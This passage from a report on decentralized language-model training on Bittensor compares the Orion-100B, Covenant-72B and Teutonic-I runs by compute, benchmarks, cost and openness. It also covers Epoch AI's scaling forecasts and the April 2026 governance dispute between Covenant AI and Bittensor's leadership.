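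### IOTA's test runs and Orion-100B

IOTA took longer to get going. After the 15-billion-parameter launch collapsed in June 2025, Macrocosmos went back to a 1.5-billion-parameter model split into three stages. Cruz reports more than 700 experiments on it between August 2025 and April 2026, using almost 15 trillion tokens. The experiments made the system roughly ten times as fast, and Macrocosmos did not intend them to produce a useful model.

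Orion-100B followed, with 100 billion parameters split into 16 stages. Macrocosmos rented 48 A100s, which are older Nvidia chips, in five US data centres. Each group of 16 chips held one complete copy of the model, and the three groups merged their work after about 10 inner steps. The median connection speeds were 856 Mb/s for uploads and 1,322 Mb/s for downloads, much faster than most home connections. ResBM compressed the activations by a factor of 64, from 140.6 MB to 2.2 MB per transfer.

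The run, which Cruz describes as a test of the system, processed about 1.1 billion tokens in two days before Macrocosmos stopped it because of the cost. The loss fell steadily over 28 cycles of training and merging, and the three copies stayed consistent with each other. That is a real advance on the collapse a year earlier, since many engineers had doubted that a pipeline this long could work over the internet. But 1.1 billion tokens is far too few to train a model of this size, and Cruz gives no benchmark scores. The run also used only 48 rented chips of one type and had no outside miners, so it did not test how the system handles the strangers, mixed hardware and frequent dropouts that make a subnet difficult.

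Cruz estimates that Orion trained about 65% as fast as the same chips would in a single data centre. Each cycle had 100.2 minutes of training and 22.2 minutes of merging, so training took up 81.8% of the time. If the 65% covers only the training phase, the overall speed was closer to 53%. Cruz expects that merging after every 100 steps would raise the share of time spent training to 97.8% without making the model worse. Small-scale tests by Sarfi and colleagues give some reason to doubt that the model would be as good, because DiLoCo did worse when workers exchanged updates less often.

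Orion was cheaper to join than Covenant-72B, but the two systems did about the same amount of training per dollar after adjusting for Orion's larger model. Cruz points out that 16 A100s can rent for as little as $20 an hour, compared with $50 for a Covenant-72B miner's eight B200s, and one person can join Orion with a single chip at $1.25 an hour. All 48 of Orion's chips together, at $60 an hour, processed about 9,000 tokens per second while training. A single Covenant-72B miner was meant to process about 9,800.

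### Which run was the largest

Both teams describe their run as the largest of its kind. Cruz counts parameters, of which Orion-100B has more. Lidin and colleagues also count the computing that went into the model, which can be estimated with a common rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make its guess and about four more to compute the gradient. The rule gives the following figures:

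| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templar-1B | 1.2 billion | 100–200 billion | 0.7–1.4 × 10²¹ |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |
| LLaMA-2-70B (data centre) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ |

By this measure, Covenant-72B used more than 700 times as much computing as Orion-100B. Orion-100B used slightly less than the low estimate for Templar-1B. Running without pauses at 9,000 tokens per second, Orion's 48 chips would need almost four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B was trained on.

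### Teutonic-I

After Covenant AI left, Subnet 3 went back to contests. TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* describes a plan to reach 30 billion parameters within a month and eventually a trillion. The models grew more slowly than planned. The first contest began in April with a model of 0.9 billion parameters, and the contest that produced Teutonic-I began seven weeks later with 8.6 billion, although the makers of Teutonic-I market it as 10B.

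Each duel used sequences of 2,048 tokens. The evaluator resampled the differences in loss between king and challenger 10,000 times to estimate how far the average might be off by chance. The challenger won only if a cautious estimate of its improvement was above 0.0015. The test was strict enough that luck should have decided only about one duel in a thousand. Challengers won 203 of the 2,163 duels held over 70 days. dendriteholdings released the 191st king as the best, without explaining why it was better than later kings.

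Teutonic-I scored 75.3% on MMLU, compared with 67.1% for Covenant-72B, which has more than eight times as many parameters. It scored higher on ten of the eleven benchmarks, all except HellaSwag. But dendriteholdings acknowledges that nobody has independently reproduced the scores, and that the published details are not enough to do so exactly. The model's description also leaves out the names of the 12 datasets used in the contest and whether anyone checked them for benchmark questions. Training on those questions can raise a model's scores without making it more capable.

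It is also unclear how much of this ability came from the contest, because dendriteholdings does not name the model that was the first king. There is good reason to suspect that it descended from Qwen3.5-9B, a model by Alibaba's Qwen team. Teutonic-I uses an architecture called Quasar, and SILX AI's *Quasar-10B* says that model's developers started with Qwen3.5's trained parameters and replaced some of the layers. Teutonic-I also matches the Qwen team's specifications for Qwen3.5-9B in the number and width of its layers, its vocabulary and its pattern of attention layers. CortexLM's *Teutonic-1-Chat-Preview*, which introduces a later chat version, places that version in the Qwen3.5 "lineage" and asks users to respect Qwen's licence terms.

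The contest probably began with Qwen's parameters, although this evidence doesn't prove it, since anyone can train the same architecture from scratch. Miners are unlikely to have done so in the time available. To match the 1.46 million H100 hours that Macrocosmos and colleagues cite for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of about the same size, they would have needed about 870 H100s running continuously for 70 days.

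If the first king was Quasar-10B, the contest achieved a lot, because dendriteholdings gives that model an MMLU score of only 49.6%. But some of the gain could have come from recovering abilities that Qwen3.5 had before SILX AI replaced its layers. Miners may also have borrowed from other models. They could use any data and training method, and TAO Daily's *Teutonic SN3 is cooking a 24B looped transformer* says that only the loss counted. Neither account mentions a rule against training on a stronger model's output or copying parameters from a compatible model.

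The chat version's scores don't settle the matter, because CortexLM trained it much further, including with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. In CortexLM's own comparison from September 2026, the chat version scored 88.6% on the MATH-500 test, while Qwen3.5-9B scored 68.2%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the chat version scored 69.8% and Qwen3.5-9B scored 73.2%.

The next contest may be easier to interpret. *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, posted by greyAll on Hugging Face, describes a starting model for Subnet 3 with about 110 billion parameters, of which about 7.3 billion are active for any one token. Its parameters are random, so all of the finished model's abilities will have come from the miners' training. If the rules stay the same, though, miners could still train it on text from stronger models.

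## What outsiders concluded about quality, scale and openness

Few people outside the subnets have assessed these runs, and those who have relied mostly on the teams' own figures.

### Quality

The best-known outside assessment comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) judged that Covenant-72B matched LLaMA-2, a model from 2023, and might seem "a bit old fashioned" in 2026. He was interested in how miners had trained it. He wrote that distributed training could shift power away from a few companies, including Anthropic, but only if it caught up with the frontier. He counted about 160 chips in the Covenant-72B run, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for a frontier model. He could imagine such methods producing many of the models that run on people's own devices, while proprietary models dominate the cloud.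 Clark took the benchmark scores from the technical report and did not test the model himself.

LLaMA-2-70B was nearly three years old by then, and Covenant-72B compares much less well with newer models. Lidin and colleagues report MMLU-Pro scores of 40.9% for its chat version, 35.2% for LLaMA-2-70B and 45.4% for K2. Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model from 2026 with about an eighth as many parameters as Covenant-72B, scored 73.2% in CortexLM's comparison. The two teams may have set up the test differently, and Qwen's training after pretraining probably helped a good deal, so the 32-point gap may not be due to pretraining alone. Still, anyone choosing a model to use in 2026 would have had little reason to pick Covenant-72B.

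Older baselines are better for judging whether training over the internet harms a model, because a recent model trained with far more computing would win anyway. LLaMA-2-70B is similar to Covenant-72B in size and architecture. But training data improved after 2023, and Covenant-72B learned mostly from DCLM, a filtered collection of web text from 2024. The better data may have hidden some loss of quality from SparseLoCo. Lidin and colleagues say their method also did better than AdamW on school and exam questions when both used the same data, but only in small experiments.

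Nobody appears to have published independent benchmark results for Covenant-72B or Teutonic-I, although both models are free to download. The closest is a table that dendriteholdings published with Teutonic-I. Its scores for Covenant-72B agree with those of Lidin and colleagues, and it adds four tests that they did not report for the base model, so someone probably ran the model again. But dendriteholdings does not say who did, and it belongs to the project that replaced Templar on Subnet 3.

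The same table includes Quasar-Preview, a model with 18 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Covenant-72B. It averages 59.8% over 11 tests, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B. Its lead comes entirely from one mathematics test, MATH-500. Without that test, Covenant-72B leads narrowly, by 61.2% to 58.6%.

### Scale

In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that training a frontier-sized model over the internet is probably feasible, but that no decentralized group is likely to gather enough chips to do it this decade.

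Its case for feasibility relies on methods that earlier runs had not used. INTELLECT-1 sent every value of its updates, rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits and sending only a quarter of the values would cut the traffic to an eighth, leaving room for a model eight times as large. That model would also need eight times as much text, so the run could use about 64 times as much computing.

However, adding machines makes training less efficient. Epoch AI cites research on DiLoCo in which going from one machine to eight had the same effect on the model as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 machines would need about six times the computing of a data centre to produce an equally good model, and 20 machines would need about 1.8 times. These figures come from DiLoCo, so SparseLoCo may lose more or less efficiency.

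Epoch AI put Templar's speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Templar was the largest active network Epoch AI had found, but it was about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre such as Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta (3 × 10²⁰). The finished run suggests that Templar's average speed was much lower, closer to 6 × 10¹⁶, which is about 5,000 times slower than Fairwater. At 9 × 10¹⁷, miners would have completed the estimated 4.8 × 10²³ operations for Covenant-72B in about six days, but the rounds took about 91 days. Counting the work of miners whose updates Gauntlet left out would explain only a small part of the difference.

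Epoch AI estimates that the computing used in decentralized training projects increased 600,000-fold from 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold a year at the frontier. The largest completed decentralized runs had still used about 1,000 times less computing than models such as xAI's Grok 4. If both trends held, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years, in mid-2031.

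To judge whether the growth could last, Epoch AI looked at how many chips such a network might attract. The world had the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s, and the largest data centres each held less than 2% of them, so there is plenty of hardware in principle. The difficulty is getting its owners to take part. Epoch AI used two existing networks as guides:

- Folding@home, whose volunteers lend their computers for simulating proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. In 100 days, that would be enough for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, similar in scale to GPT-4 or Llama 3.
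- Bitcoin miners have about $30 billion of equipment and infrastructure. The same money would pay for a one-gigawatt AI data centre, which could train a model with about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for the frontier in 2025.

From these examples, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, and that the current growth rate could last three to six years. The lower factor is hard to reconcile with its figure for Templar, 9 × 10¹⁷, because folding@home's peak was less than three times that. It fits the slower speed calculated from the finished run, since folding@home's peak was about 40 times that speed. The Bitcoin comparison is also generous, because Bitcoin's specialised machines cannot train language models and people would have to spend the $30 billion again on other chips.

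Epoch AI made its forecast while the 72-billion-parameter run was still under way. The finished model does not change the forecast much, since its training compute falls within the range Epoch AI had already given for the largest runs. Another year of 20-fold growth would require a run of about 10²⁵ operations by March 2027. Orion-100B used far less compute than Covenant-72B, and dendriteholdings gives no estimate of Teutonic-I's.

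The forecast also matters for regulation because many proposals for monitoring AI depend on the assumption that training a powerful model requires large data centres, which governments can find. Epoch AI argues that such rules cannot reach models small enough for people to train together over the internet. Covenant-72B is too weak for that to matter much now, but a network the size of folding@home would let people train models on the scale of GPT-4 beyond the reach of these rules.

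### Openness

Cruz objects that Covenant-72B was open only in its protocol, because so few people could afford to take part. Each miner needed eight B200s, which at $50 an hour would cost about $36,000 a month. Emissions might cover the cost, but a newcomer would have to pay first and risk a fall in the token's price. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* describes contributors using "commodity GPUs and ordinary home internet connections", which is hard to reconcile with the hardware requirement.

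Cruz stands to gain from this argument, because Macrocosmos promotes IOTA as the cheaper alternative. Macrocosmos rented all the chips for Orion-100B itself, so that run was less open than Templar's. Its public network, Train at Home, accepts consumer machines, but Cruz describes it as a demonstration that needs more work before it can train large models at an acceptable speed. Neither company has yet shown that people with ordinary computers can help pretrain a large model.

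Covenant AI does not appear to have answered Cruz, but it had already acknowledged a related problem. In a March 2026 session described in TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap*, the team said that token prices and the cost of B200s had left miners little room to optimise, and that performance had stopped improving compared with the earlier, smaller runs. The team was preparing a run that would combine data parallelism with splitting the model between machines, which could reduce the hardware each miner needs.

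It is also unclear how many independent people took part. Lidin and colleagues counted 70 IDs, but IDs can change hands and one person can hold several. 1Covenant, the account that published the model, lists "20+ independent contributors", which may refer only to the number taking part at any one time.

Gauntlet cannot establish the number of independent operators either, because someone who owns five suitable machines and trains honestly on all of them would pass as five miners. Counting operators would require evidence about who controlled the machines or received the payments. The number matters because one operator would find it much harder to stop or manipulate a run with 70 independent operators than a run with five.

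### The April 2026 dispute

Control of the network became a public issue when Covenant AI left Bittensor. It had run the subnets Templar, Basilica (for rented computing) and Grail (for reinforcement learning). On 9 April 2026 its founder, Sam Dare, called Bittensor's governance "decentralization theatre", The Block reported. Three people, known as the triumvirate, manage the shared account that approves network upgrades. Dare alleged that Steeves effectively controlled the group and made changes without consensus.

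Dare also accused Steeves of suspending emissions to Covenant AI's subnets, removing its power to moderate its own channels, deprecating its infrastructure without consultation, and timing token sales to put pressure on the company. According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), Steeves replied the next day that he had no power to suspend emissions and had only sold some of his alpha, as any holder could. He admitted temporarily preventing Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism, and said he did not know what the charge about infrastructure meant. He did not answer the claim that he controlled the triumvirate.

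Both men may be partly right about emissions. Emissions still followed the net flow of TAO, so a large holder could reduce a subnet's share by selling its alpha. Steeves said he sold because the three subnets were not running and were destroying nearly all their emissions. Templar's team had chosen to destroy most of its miners' emissions after the 72B run, but Subnet 3 was still active. According to TAO Daily, its Crusades contest was paying the leading miner about $5,000 a day.

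Dare and Steeves both sold tokens, but the public evidence about Dare's sales is more specific. TAO Daily cites blockchain records of two transfers, of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO, worth about $10 million in total, within hours of Dare's announcement. Steeves put his own sales at less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams, while Fish, a subnet owner who defended Steeves, put them at roughly 5% of Steeves's token holdings. TAO's price fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement, and many investors accused Dare of cashing out at their expense. The records show that Dare sold but don't establish his motive, since someone who had lost faith in the network would also have had reason to sell.

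Other subnet owners mostly sided with Steeves. In TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit*, Will Squires, a co-founder of Macrocosmos, said that Steeves had funded Templar, written its first incentive rules and hired its first staff. TAO Daily gives these statements weight because the owners had commercial reasons to stay neutral. But the owners also had reason to defend Bittensor, since their tokens depend on confidence in the network. Steeves's early help to Templar has little relevance to whether he controlled the triumvirate.

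Steeves restarted Subnet 3 as Teutonic within days. According to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*, Dare still held the subnet's owner key, and Steeves warned people not to buy its token until the matter was resolved. The relaunch supports the argument that a subnet can survive its owner's departure. It also suggests that Steeves had considerable influence over a subnet he did not formally own.

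Within three days of the exit, Bittensor had a proposal to make sudden departures harder, described in TAO Daily's *Locked Stake & Conviction*. Owners and investors could lock their alpha to show long-term commitment. Steeves planned to introduce the locks first and votes on subnet ownership later, according to TAO Daily's *Bittensor community presses Const on the Conviction upgrade*.

On 31 May he locked his own public wallet, which held about 279,000 TAO, worth some $70 million. TAO Daily's *Bittensor isn’t going anywhere. Neither is Const* reports that he would have to give public notice and wait about a year before withdrawing roughly 90% of it. The lock protects other holders from a sudden sale, but it does not reduce his influence and could increase it if locked tokens come to decide who owns a subnet.

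Dare said Covenant AI would continue its work outside Bittensor, but the company does not appear to have announced a new training run. Some people connected with Templar's training work have moved towards OpenAgents, a project that plans to pay contributors in bitcoin, according to OpenAgents' *OAPN #3*. Covenant-72B remains available under an open licence, so other teams can still test it or train it further.
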